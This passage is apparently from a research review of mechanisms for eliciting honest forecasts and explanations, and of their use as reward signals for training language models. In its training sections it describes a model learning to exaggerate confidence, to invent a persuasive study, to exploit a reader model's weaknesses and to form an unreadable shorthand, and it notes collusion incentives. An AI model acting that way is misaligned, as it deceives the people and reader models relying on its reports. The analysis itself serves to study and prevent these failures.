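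Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, warns against letting one model read the advice, make the decision, judge whether it worked and set the payments, because an adviser could then influence the verdict that determines its own reward. He proves that this influence reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2*L*ε, where ε measures how much a report can change the probabilities of different verdicts and *L* measures how much the payment depends on the verdict. Larger payments do not help, because *L* rises with them. When the verdict is a real outcome that the experts cannot affect, ε is zero. The deliberation mechanism has this protection as long as it waits for the outcome, but the self-resolving variant does not.

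For large groups, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a tree of supervisors. Each one reads a few reports and passes a combined belief and rationale to the supervisor above. With a thousand experts in groups of ten, three levels are enough and nobody reads more than ten reports. The summaries must preserve each piece of evidence. If two groups rely on the same survey and their summaries don't mention it, the supervisor above them will count it twice, which is the error that rationales were meant to prevent.

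The variant closest to AI training uses a language model as the supervisor. The model can read many rationales, needs no payment and can follow the commitment rule automatically. It could also keep a running summary of the evidence, so that each new expert has only one document to check.

Theorem 5 requires the supervisor to adopt a truthful expert's belief in full, but a language model may not do this. Suppose the model moves only halfway from its current forecast to the reported belief. An expert who believes 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5 will then do best to report 0.9, because this brings the forecast to 0.7. The report is false, and it will mislead later experts who take it literally. The payment rewards experts for leading the supervisor to the right forecast, which is the same as rewarding honesty only if the supervisor responds to reports as an ideal reasoner would.

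Language models could also serve as the experts, and their explanations would cost little. Li and colleagues estimate that a full run of their forecasting experiment on GPT-5.4-mini cost $12.66 for 3,375 calls, or less than 0.4 cents per call. But experiments in which models exchange rationales do not necessarily test whether payment elicits them. In the revision round of Schneider and Schramm's experiment, the required output format included a rationale, so the models did not have the option to stay silent, which Theorems 6 and 8 are about.

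## From a payment to a training reward

To train a model with the deliberation mechanism, a developer has to replace each of the people in it. The model being trained takes the expert's place. A second language model, the reader, replaces the supervisor; it reads the first model's report and states a probability. The developer replaces the principal and gives rewards instead of money. The expert's private evidence can be documents that the developer shows only to the model being trained, or things that model knows and the reader doesn't.

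If the developer knows the true answer, one round of training could run as follows.

1. The reader sees the question and any earlier reports, and makes a forecast. Call the probability it gives to the true answer *q*₀.
2. The model writes several attempts at a report, each with a probability and an explanation.
3. If an attempt has no explanation, its reward is 0.
4. Otherwise, the reader reads the attempt and makes a new forecast, which gives the true answer probability *q*₁. The reward is ln *q*₁ − ln *q*₀.
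5. The training algorithm makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the reader starts at 0.5 and the model writes four attempts. Three contain explanations, which move the reader's probability for the true answer to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The fourth has no explanation. The rewards are 0.470, 0.336, −0.511 and 0, with an average of 0.074. Training favours the first two attempts because their rewards are above the average, and the model becomes slightly less likely to omit an explanation.

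Subtracting ln *q*₀ matters less here than in a market. Every attempt starts from the same *q*₀, so the term cancels when the algorithm compares two explained attempts. The subtraction matters only when the algorithm compares an explained attempt with a silent one, because without it the explained attempt could never earn more.

The choice of algorithm matters more. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, compares attempts at the same question, but its standard version also divides their rewards by the spread within the group. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, and two attempts lead the reader to 0.7 and 0.9. The division gives the higher-scoring attempt +1 and the other −1, however far apart their scores were. The 0.9 attempt scores higher seven times in ten, so training favours it, although its expected log score is lower. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training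 forecasting agents, tests the effect of this normalisation with both the Brier and the log score. A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the spread.

Software can also distort the log score itself. Programmers often set a minimum probability to avoid infinite penalties, and *AlphaBet* notes that the score is then no longer exactly proper. With a minimum of 1%, for example, a forecaster who believes 98% expects a higher score from claiming certainty (−0.092) than from reporting honestly (−0.098).

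### What silence earns

In training, the commitment to ignore unexplained reports is a line of code that the reader cannot override. Forecasting researchers already use similar rules for missing forecasts. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score as its reward and describes two penalties for an answer without a valid probability. One is −0.25, the reward for a 50% forecast whatever the outcome, so it is equivalent to the commitment rule with a starting forecast of 0.5. The other is −1, the reward for being certain of the wrong answer. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), in which a model predicts how fast a piece of graphics-chip code will run, gives zero reward if the software cannot find a forecast in the output.

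The size of the penalty matters because models are often overconfident early in training. Suppose a model persuades the reader to move from 0.5 to 0.9 but is right only 60% of the time. Its expected reward is −0.29, so it would do better to stay silent, and training may suppress explanations before the model has learned to moderate them. If the model stays silent on every attempt, all the rewards are equal and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

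A penalty for silence makes this less likely. It need not push the model to invent evidence, because the model can report that it has none, which leaves the reader's forecast unchanged and earns 0. *AlphaBet* proves that this type of penalty does not change which forecasts are best, since valid outputs never incur it.

Code can check that a report contains text, but not that the text explains anything. The developer can ask for more specific content, as Schneider and Schramm did. They asked for the reasons the models' forecasts were not higher or lower, and had the models fill in separate fields such as the time left and a scenario for each outcome. Code can check that the fields are filled in, but a reader still has to judge the contents.

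If the reader simply adopts the model's stated probability, the reward will depend on that number and not on the explanation. The developer could hide the number so that only the explanation can change the reader's forecast, but the model could still write "I am 90% sure" in the explanation.

The deliberation rule also fails to elicit knowledge that a model can't put into words. Hossain and colleagues let traders submit a belief without evidence partly for this reason. They note that people may draw different conclusions from evidence that is already public, and that some cannot explain their reasons well. A model with a reliable hunch earns nothing for stating it by itself, so it has a reason to make up an explanation.

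### What an explanation costs a model

Theorem 6 depends on *c*, the cost of effort. When a language model is trained, the developer pays for the computing, and writing more does not lower the model's reward unless the developer adds a length penalty. Without that penalty, *c* is zero and the reward does not favor silence.

Developers may want a penalty anyway, because long outputs are slow and expensive. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose an explanation takes 200 tokens and the developer subtracts 0.0005 from the reward for each, so that *c* is 0.1. In the five-expert example, the first expert's report gains 0.201 nats on average, which is more than the penalty. The fifth expert's report gains 0.031, which is less, so a model in that position would learn to say nothing.

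The mechanism solves this by multiplying the gain by a large enough scale. Rewards cost the developer no money, so the developer can give every expert the fifth expert's scale without worrying about the total. The scales then no longer need to rise from one expert to the next, and it was this rise that made collusion profitable. Removing it matters more in training than among people, because one model may play all the experts. If that model receives credit for the combined reward, rising scales would encourage it to spoil an early forecast and correct it later.

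Writing an explanation can also be a net benefit to its writer. In the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, an expert learns nothing by writing its rationale, but language models often reach better answers when they write out their reasoning first. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write a thought before predicting the next token of a text. With thoughts limited to 64 tokens, it averaged 11.5% on mathematics and science tests, well below its score before training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it averaged 42.2%, and doubling that limit added almost nothing.

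Those thoughts are working notes for the model's own use. A model can think at length in private and then send a short report. The cost in Theorem 6 corresponds to the second step, turning the notes into something another reader can use. This step might reduce accuracy if the developer allows only conclusions that the model can justify to the reader. The length experiment does not measure that cost.

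### Small steps instead of an equilibrium

Theorem 8 shows that no expert gains by being dishonest while the others stay honest, but it doesn't show that a training algorithm will make a model honest. The algorithm changes the model in small steps and can reinforce only behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, so a model that never explains itself may first need examples to imitate.

If the reader stays fixed, the model adapts to that particular reader, including its mistakes, rather than playing a game with it. When the reader moves only halfway towards each reported belief, as in the earlier example, exaggeration earns a higher reward, so training will tend to find the exaggerated report even if the model has no intention to deceive.

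Known answers limit the damage, because a trick earns a reward only if it improves the reader's forecast on average. But a false explanation can still earn more than an honest one. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on some type of question. Its real reasons raise the reader's probability that its answer is right from 0.5 to 0.7, while an invented study would raise it to 0.95. The honest explanation has an expected reward of 0.29 and the invented one 0.49, because the invented one makes the reader's forecast more accurate.

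A developer can retrain the reader as the model changes, so that the reader learns to discount exaggeration. Both models then adapt at the same time, and they may settle on a shorthand that improves the reader's forecasts but that nobody else can understand.

### Several experts from one model

The mechanism is useful only if the experts know different things, and copies of one model mostly don't. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded under a logarithmic market scoring rule. All ten copies were right together or wrong together much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. With independent errors at a rate of 44%, this would almost never happen. The copies also tended to fail together on the hard questions. In the overlap model, this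 corresponds to ρ close to 1, where rationales add little. To get experts who know different things, a developer would have to use different models or give the copies different documents.

The developer must also decide which later events count towards a report's reward. The deliberation mechanism's main payment counts only the reader's next forecast, whereas reinforcement learning more often credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. If the developer does the latter and keeps the scale constant, the intermediate scores cancel, and each report earns the group's final score minus the score just before that report.

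This provides the repair that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed for false rationales. In the earlier example of the survey and the invented interview, the lie and the truth each had an expected reward of 0.082 nats under the basic payment. Adding credit for the final forecast reduces the lie's expected reward to 0.016 nats and leaves the truth's unchanged.

The drawback is noise, since an expert's reward now depends on whatever happens after its report. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses this problem for systems in which several agents write outputs and the system uses only one. It proves that a shared reward trains the agents in the right direction but includes random variation from the other agents. Subtracting a baseline that ignores the agent's own output keeps the direction and can reduce the noise.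 The score just before a report is such a baseline.

In a preregistered experiment with nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong found that agents learned faster and tolerated twice the learning rate when each was rewarded for its own contribution instead of sharing a single reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) extends contribution-based credit to agents that write in sequence, each reading the earlier outputs. Both systems base rewards on the quality of the group's answer, not on a reader's forecasts.

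*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after difference but rewards the reader for it. An agent reads another agent's answer, revises its own and earns the improvement in its score. With that reward alone, an agent that was right and stays right would earn nothing, so the full reward is the average of the improvement and the final score. That agent then earns 0.5, while one that corrects a mistake earns 1. The deliberation mechanism pays the writer, so it makes sense for a report that confirms what the reader already knew to earn nothing.

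### Paragraphs scored by a reader

Researchers rewarded text based on a reader's forecasts before the deliberation mechanism existed. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, to write paragraphs that lead readers to calibrated forecasts. When a reader's forecasts are calibrated, answers they give a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time.

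The first stage gave Llama examples to imitate. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs from Llama on the same topic, and a more capable language model combined them into one summary that stated how confident to be in each claim. If 90% of the samples named one answer and 5% another, the summary reflected those proportions. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries itself.

In the second stage they used reinforcement learning. They turned a trivia question into a broad request for a paragraph on the subject, and a reader used the paragraph to answer the original question. The reader was a pair of small models, one that extracted possible answers from the paragraph and one that assigned them probabilities. The reward was the log of the probability assigned to the correct answer. They also penalised the model being trained for departing from its first-stage behaviour, to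 stop it from exploiting the reader's weaknesses.

Band and colleagues mainly compared the model trained on the reader's log score with a version of Llama trained on the same data to give correct answers, without regard to confidence. The model trained on the log score produced significantly better calibrated forecasts, with accuracy as good or better. This also held when people read the paragraphs, although none had taken part in the training, so the model had learned more than the quirks of its artificial reader.

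With simulated readers, the improvement extended to science and biomedical questions. It also held for individual claims in biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not trained on. The model was about as well calibrated as several methods based on GPT-4, a much larger model, but its claims were much less accurate.

The reward is nearly the same as in the algorithm above. It leaves out the reader's starting score, but that makes no difference when one writer produces every attempt. The bigger difference is in the text. In a sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model assigns 75% confidence to the claim that he worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, but gives no reason for the figure. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore anything they already knew, so they had no evidence of their own to combine with the paragraph. The experiment shows that a reader's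 score can teach a model to express confidence accurately, but it does not test whether the same score teaches a model to reveal its evidence.

### Thoughts scored by the next word

The reward in RLP is closer to the mechanism's formula. RLP gives this reward during pretraining, when a model first learns to predict ordinary text. The model reads the start of a document, writes a thought and then predicts the next token. The reward is the log probability it gives to the actual token, minus the log probability that a slightly older version of the model gives to that token without a thought. On average, this equals the improvement in log score.

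Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the reward verifier-free because it needs no separate program to check answers. It still needs ground truth, which is the next token in the document.

They describe the older version of the model as a protection against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. But their published update rule compares several thoughts at the same point in the text and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. The score without a thought is the same for all of them, so it cancels, just as ln *q*₀ does among explained attempts. It provides a baseline for measuring whether thinking helps, but it does not affect which thoughts the training favours.

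Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a larger one from Nvidia. The table gives their average scores on mathematics and science tests. "Further training" is a standard programme, the same for every model, that uses worked examples and then rewards for correct answers.

| Model | Without RLP | With RLP | Without RLP, after further training | With RLP, after further training |
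|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

Further training alone would have produced most of the larger model's 18.5-point gain. The lasting advantage is about three points for each model. RLP also lowered the larger model's score on one set of competition mathematics problems from 70.6% to 57.2%, before further training raised it to 75.0%.

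RLP's advantage does not come from using more computing. In another test on the smaller model, ordinary pretraining used the same amount of computing as RLP and 35 times as much text, but averaged 38.0%, against 43.4% for RLP.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) also had a model reason before predicting the next token, but rewarded it only for getting the token right. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of compute, the model trained with the log-score reward averaged 42.9%, compared with 35.7% for the right-or-wrong reward. The methods also choose their training tokens differently, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

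RLP shows that rewarding a gain in log score can train useful reasoning on a large scale. But the same network writes the thought and makes the prediction, so a thought has to help only the model that wrote it. An abbreviation that only this model understands would get the same reward as a clear explanation if it improved the prediction equally.

### Training on resolved forecasts

Resolved forecasting questions provide the kind of ground truth that Srinivasan and colleagues had in mind. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* uses the negative Brier score to reward a model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of this size, trained on a proper score, matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The survey calls this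 suggestive evidence that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

The Brier score alone may not be the best reward when the model has to supply an answer as well as a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 forecasting examples, most of which asked for a short answer in words. When the model had low confidence in its answer, being right made little difference to its Brier score, so the reward did little to encourage a search for a better answer. Adding a reward for correctness improved accuracy without harming the Brier score on the validation questions. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of cases.

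A reader's gain in log score could have a similar weakness. On a hard question, every explanation may leave the reader's forecast almost unchanged, and a promising line of reasoning will then get almost the same reward as a useless one.

Developers can still train a model on outcomes, although waiting for them is slow. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent searches the web, makes forecasts on open questions and receives its reward when the questions resolve. The researchers trained it for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions and reported improvements over the period. For predictions about computer code, as in *GPU Forecasters*, a developer can run the code and measure the result.

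The survey raises two doubts about this line of work. Some resolved questions may already appear in a model's pretraining data, in which case a correct forecast may come partly from memory. Researchers also need to compare training on proper scores with a separate calibrator, a tool that corrects a model's probabilities afterwards, using equal data and compute. If the calibrator did as well, training on the reward would have done little more than adjust the model's probabilities.

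All these rewards score the model's own probability. The model's reasoning affects the reward only by changing that probability, and a reader doesn't have to learn anything from the reasoning. These results show that proper scores work as training signals for forecasts, which the deliberation mechanism requires, but they provide little evidence about explanations.

### No direct test found

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that applied the deliberation mechanism to language models, either to pay fixed models or to train new ones. Each experiment above tests some of its parts. Band and colleagues used a separate reader, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded the gain from a piece of text. Neither team used several experts with overlapping evidence, the situation where Srinivasan and colleagues expect explanations to be valuable.

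To test this directly, experimenters could give several models different but overlapping documents, as Li and colleagues did in their forecasting experiment, and train them with the reader's gain in log score as the reward. A second group would train on the same questions but be rewarded for probabilities given without explanations. If the mechanism works as intended, the first group's final forecasts should be more accurate on new questions. Since the experimenters would know which documents each model had received, they could also check whether its explanation described that evidence or invented something more persuasive.

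Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that a developer who knows the answers can train a model on a reader's log score, or on how much a piece of reasoning improves that score, and get measurable benefits. All these experiments depend on a known answer, whether from a trivia database, the next token of a document or the outcome of an event. Without a known answer, the developer cannot calculate *q*₀ or *q*₁, because both are probabilities of the true answer.

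## Using a later belief in place of the outcome

When nobody will ever learn the outcome, a principal can still compare an early forecast with a later one from someone who has seen more evidence. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market around this idea for questions such as what effect a policy had or whether a social media post is misinformation.

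1. Experts arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with its own private evidence and states a new probability, without a rationale.
2. After every report, the principal ends the market with a small fixed probability, so no expert knows whether it will be the last.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last *k* experts receive a flat fee, whatever they reported.
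5. Every earlier expert receives a payment that depends on how much closer it brought the forecast to the last one.

If the last forecast is *r*, an expert who moved the forecast from *s* to *q* receives

*r* × ln(*q*/*s*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*)).

This is a market scoring rule based on the cross-entropy score, which averages the log score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities in the last forecast. An expert who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 receives 0.167 if the market ends at 0.8 and loses 0.172 if it ends at 0.4. The principal could instead draw a pretend outcome from the last forecast's probabilities and apply the ordinary log score. The average payment would be the same, but individual payments would vary more.

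The intermediate scores still cancel, because the principal compares every scored expert's forecast with the same last forecast. In a market that starts at 0.5, the scored payments total at most 0.693, and the principal also owes the flat fees.

### Why paying for agreement invites exaggeration

An expert with no influence over the last forecast would do best to report the value it expects that forecast to have on average. If the later experts are honest and believe its report, this value is its own belief, because an expert that expected new evidence to raise the forecast should already have raised its own forecast. In the running example, the expert's evidence moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.7, so an honest report has an expected payment of 0.082 nats, the same as if the principal learned the outcome.

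But the last forecaster has read the expert's report, so the expert can influence the number that determines its payment. In the extreme case, nobody else arrives and a trusting principal adopts the report as its final belief. The formula then pays more for agreement on a confident forecast than on a cautious one, whatever the expert's evidence. An expert who claims 0.9 receives 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368, and one who claims near certainty receives almost 0.693.

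This incentive can even lead an expert to favour the answer it thinks less likely. In an example from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, an expert's evidence slightly favours no, so its honest belief is 0.49, but it could pretend to have evidence that justifies 0.99. If the next expert is the last and knows almost nothing, the lie raises the first expert's cross-entropy score from −0.693 to −0.055.

The principal could hide the report from the last forecaster, for instance by running a second market with separate participants. This removes the expert's influence but creates the opposite incentive, to report a forecast closer to 0.5, because the expert expects a group without its evidence to do the same. If the group is one person whose evidence is right 70% of the time, the expert does best to report 0.53 instead of 0.70. With ten such people, the best report rises only to 0.65. *Mechanisms for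 belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a game that rewards two players for labelling a picture identically, in which a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx".

### How later evidence removes the incentive

Now suppose that the report is public and that honest experts follow, each with an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. They believe the false claim of 0.9, but their own clues depend on the true answer, which the first expert thinks is yes with a probability of only 0.7. It therefore expects their evidence to pull the forecast back down. Lemma 1 in the 2023 paper gives the forecast it should expect at the end, which can be written as

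0.7 + *w* × (0.9 − 0.7),

where *w* is the share of the exaggeration that survives. Putting this into the payment formula gives an expected payment of

−0.071 + 0.439 × *w*.

If none of the exaggeration survives, the claim earns −0.071, the same as it would if scored against the real outcome. Honesty earns 0.082, so exaggerating earns more only if over 35% of the exaggeration survives. The table is an illustration calculated from Lemma 1.

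| Later experts | Share of the exaggeration that survives | Expected last forecast | Expected payment for claiming 0.9 | Expected payment for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.871 | 0.305 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.827 | 0.207 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.775 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| 11 | 34% | 0.768 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.727 | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Real outcome used instead | 0% | 0.700 | −0.071 | 0.082 |

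With ten successors the lie still earns slightly more than the truth, and with eleven it earns slightly less. The lie loses its advantage even though the later experts still believe it, because they add enough evidence of their own to make it matter less.

The example works only if the expert could credibly report 0.9. In the model, everyone knows which clues each expert might have received and what belief each clue would justify. If the first expert's clue could only justify 0.3 or 0.7, the others would know that 0.9 was impossible and could ignore it. So the example assumes that the first expert sometimes receives a stronger clue, and that nobody else can see which clue it received.

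Smaller lies are harder to deter. If the expert could also credibly claim 0.8, doing so would earn more than honesty with fewer than 15 successors. If the expert could credibly report any number, a slight exaggeration would always earn more than honesty. Even with 20 successors, a claim of 0.71 earns a little more than an honest 0.70.

### How many later experts are enough

Theorem 1 limits how far a false report can shift the last forecast that an expert expects. If the last forecaster has *k* independent pieces of evidence that the expert lacks, the shift is at most

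¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^*k*.

Here η (eta) is a lower bound on the probability of every clue, whether the true answer is yes or no. A small η allows very strong clues, and therefore big lies. The other parameter, δ (delta), describes the least informative expert. Each clue that expert might receive has a probability if the answer is yes and a probability if it is no. The square root of their product, summed over all the clues, is 1 − δ. This sum equals 1 if the expert's evidence is worthless and 0 if it is conclusive.

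If each clue is right 70% of the time, the sum is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.917, so the bound shrinks by about 8% with each additional expert and halves with every eight added. If each clue is right only 60% of the time, it takes 34 experts to halve the bound. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen also find that the required number of experts depends much more on δ than on η.

Theorem 4 gives a *k* large enough to make honesty strictly the best choice. It assumes a minimum gap between any two clues an expert might receive, which rules out very small lies. By Theorem 6, it is then a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium for all experts to report truthfully and believe the earlier reports. A principal who does not know the gap can instead choose *k* so that no expert gains more than some small amount by lying. Like other mechanisms of this type, this one also has equilibria in which the reports carry no information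 or everyone swaps yes and no.

The guarantee may require many more experts than the example suggests. Suppose the first expert is equally likely to receive a weak clue, which justifies 0.7 or 0.3, or a strong one, which justifies 0.9 or 0.1. Then η is 0.05 and δ is 0.083, and Theorem 4 requires 86 later experts, although 11 are enough to make the claim of 0.9 unprofitable. Part of the difference comes from loose inequalities in the proof. With ten later experts, for example, the bound in Theorem 1 is about 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't shift by more than 1.

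A large *k* is expensive. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen suggest stopping the market after each report with probability 1/(*T* + *k*), where *T* is roughly the number of experts the principal wants to score. With *T* = 20 and *k* = 86, the market would last for 106 reports on average, and each expert would have a 56% chance of receiving only the flat fee. A principal that trusts *k* people can place them at the end instead of stopping at random.

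### What the theorems assume

The experts must have a common prior, update by Bayes' rule without mistakes and care only about their average payment, and they must all know this about one another. Each clue must lead to a different belief, so that later experts can infer the evidence behind a forecast. The clues must also be conditionally independent. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen point out that theorems about ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions.

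Their main addition is a requirement that every expert know at least a little and that no expert's evidence be arbitrarily strong. In an ordinary market, an ignorant successor doesn't affect what an earlier expert should report, because the outcome determines the payment. Here the successors' evidence gives experts a reason to be honest, so an expert who expects them to be lazy or badly informed has a reason to exaggerate. The principal also needs an estimate of how informative the experts are to know how large *k* should be.

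In the model, experts get their evidence without effort. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen leave the case where evidence takes effort to future work. They warn that the experts' clues might then no longer be independent once the answer is fixed, because the clues would also depend on the experts' effort and skill.

### Adding rationales

In 2025 Srinivasan and colleagues combined this market with the deliberation mechanism. They used the variant in which the principal is also the supervisor and again commits to ignoring reports without a rationale. After each report, the principal ends the process with a small, constant probability. Its last recorded belief replaces the outcome, and it pays each expert according to how far their report moved its belief towards that last one.

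If everyone is honest and the other assumptions hold, an expert's expected payment is the same as it would be with a known outcome. The same payment scales are therefore enough to compensate the expert for writing a rationale.

The 2025 description does not mention a flat fee for the last experts and relies on a small stopping probability. How small it must be depends on the available lies and on how much the later experts know. In the running example, if the process has a 5% chance of stopping after each report, an expert who claims 0.9 earns about 0.090 on average, more than the 0.082 for honesty. With a 4% chance, claiming 0.9 earns about 0.067, and honesty earns more.

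The strict equilibrium result does not automatically carry over to the model of rationales. Theorem 4 needs a finite list of clues with a minimum gap between them, but the model draws evidence from a bell curve, so any belief is credible and evidence can be arbitrarily strong. Without the minimum gap, a small exaggeration can still benefit the expert, as in the example of 0.71. The mechanism might still make experts approximately honest, but Srinivasan and colleagues do not prove this.

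They also argue that misleading rationales should be harder to sustain than misleading forecasts, because later experts can correct them. This is plausible when a later expert knows the facts, though no theorem covers it. But rationales give experts a new way to influence the last belief.

In the earlier example of the survey and the invented interview, the lie led the next expert to move from 0.7 to 0.845, but it earned the first expert no more than the truth when the outcome was known. If the mechanism instead stops there and scores the first expert against 0.845, the lie earns 0.205 and the truth 0.082. Overlapping evidence, which is the reason for asking for rationales, also violates the market's assumption that the clues are independent.

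The principal's honesty matters more here than in the version with a known outcome, because its final belief now also replaces the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a language model, which needs no payment, would make the self-resolving version more practical. The mechanism would then use the model's final belief as the standard, including any mistakes in it.

### Experiments with people

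Srinivasan, Karger and Chen report no experiments with their market and call empirical tests the most important next step. The closest evidence comes from a simpler method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). They divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast.

Neither group sees the other's forecasts, so forecasters have no one to mislead, but they may hold back private information. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has read an obscure article available only in an uncommon language. They propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. They also acknowledge that forecasters could settle on a quick guess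 instead of doing research. In their model, one forecaster known to work hard is enough to prevent this if the others expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group rewarded for matching the real outcome, a group rewarded by reciprocal scoring, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored on the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. According to Lehmann, the two rewarded groups also spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources.

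This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, not one another's. They may have assumed that this team would be much more accurate than they were. The superforecasters' own rewards depended on the real outcomes. The study therefore shows that people can perform well when judged against a trusted, better-informed group, but it does not test a group judged only against its own later opinion.

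The second study had no ground truth. Two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' median estimates were similar, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting policy recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method rewards agreement and both teams could have relied on the same public information.

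Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting beliefs without ground truth and describes the evidence for them as "sparse and weak". He advises against using them in science, policy or business yet, or in any setting where the truth is available for comparison. Theorists had already pointed out that even when honesty is an equilibrium, dishonest equilibria can pay as much or more. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which this happened. Online workers repeatedly received a simple private signal and earned money according to how their reports compared with other people's. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. A control group paid a fixed amount was more honest.

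Lehmann notes that this game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort. A fixed payment might do worse on tasks that require research. Still, the experiment shows that people can find and use a profitable dishonest equilibrium even when an honest one exists.

Most of the other experiments provide little evidence about the payments themselves, because the researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most without explaining how the payments worked. In one study by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people who answered hypothetically said they would give 77%. A third group, who also answered hypothetically but were told that truthful answers paid best, said they would give 47%. Lehmann attributes results of this kind to the announcement, which might work just as well with no mechanism behind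 it.

Explaining the incentives can make people's reports less truthful, even when the truth is known. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances to win a prize so that honest reporting is the best choice even for people who dislike risk. Participants who received information about the incentives reported less truthfully, and their reports were biased towards the centre of the scale. When Danz and colleagues let people choose directly among the available payments, most did not choose the one that is best in theory.

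In a 2020 working paper by Danz and colleagues, an earlier version of the study, participants did a task in which they already knew the correct probability. When the incentives were transparent, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews experiments on other payments and concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

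These results may not carry over to language models in training. Many of the failures came from people misunderstanding or distrusting the payments, whereas a training algorithm responds directly to the rewards. This also makes exaggeration more of a concern. An algorithm that compares thousands of attempts can learn to report 0.9 instead of 0.7 because the reward is slightly higher, a difference a person might never notice.

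## Why the principal's belief is a weak substitute for the truth

The self-resolving payment uses the principal's final belief in place of the true outcome. This works only if an honest expert expects that belief to equal its own on average and has little power to change it, as would be the case with the outcome. The 2023 proof secures both conditions by assuming that later experts have fresh, independent evidence and that the principal updates without error. These assumptions are doubtful when experts explain themselves, and more doubtful when the experts and the principal are language models. Most of the facts behind these doubts come from published research, but applying them to the self-resolving deliberation mechanism often takes a further inference.

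### Independent evidence runs out

Srinivasan and colleagues proved their 2023 market theorem for conditionally independent clues. In the deliberation model, such clues have an overlap ρ of 0, and rationales add nothing. The theorem therefore does not apply where explanations help. Neither paper mentions this conflict, but it follows from their assumptions.

The 2025 model suggests a way around this problem. Srinivasan and colleagues note that, once the answer is fixed, an expert's residual signal is independent of everything earlier experts knew. If every expert gives a full and true rationale, the principal can treat the deliberation as a series of independent clues, and the market argument seems to apply again.

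But the residual signals shrink. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 1, all the experts after the first together add only four experts' worth of information, however many arrive. The 2023 bound keeps shrinking only if each expert multiplies the influence of an earlier lie by at most 1 − δ. In the bell-curve model with τ = 1, an expert with *I* units of new information multiplies that influence by e^(−*I*/4). The table gives the product of these factors when ρ = 0.2.

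| Experts after the first | α = 1 | All overlap comes from one common source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 0.37 | 0 |

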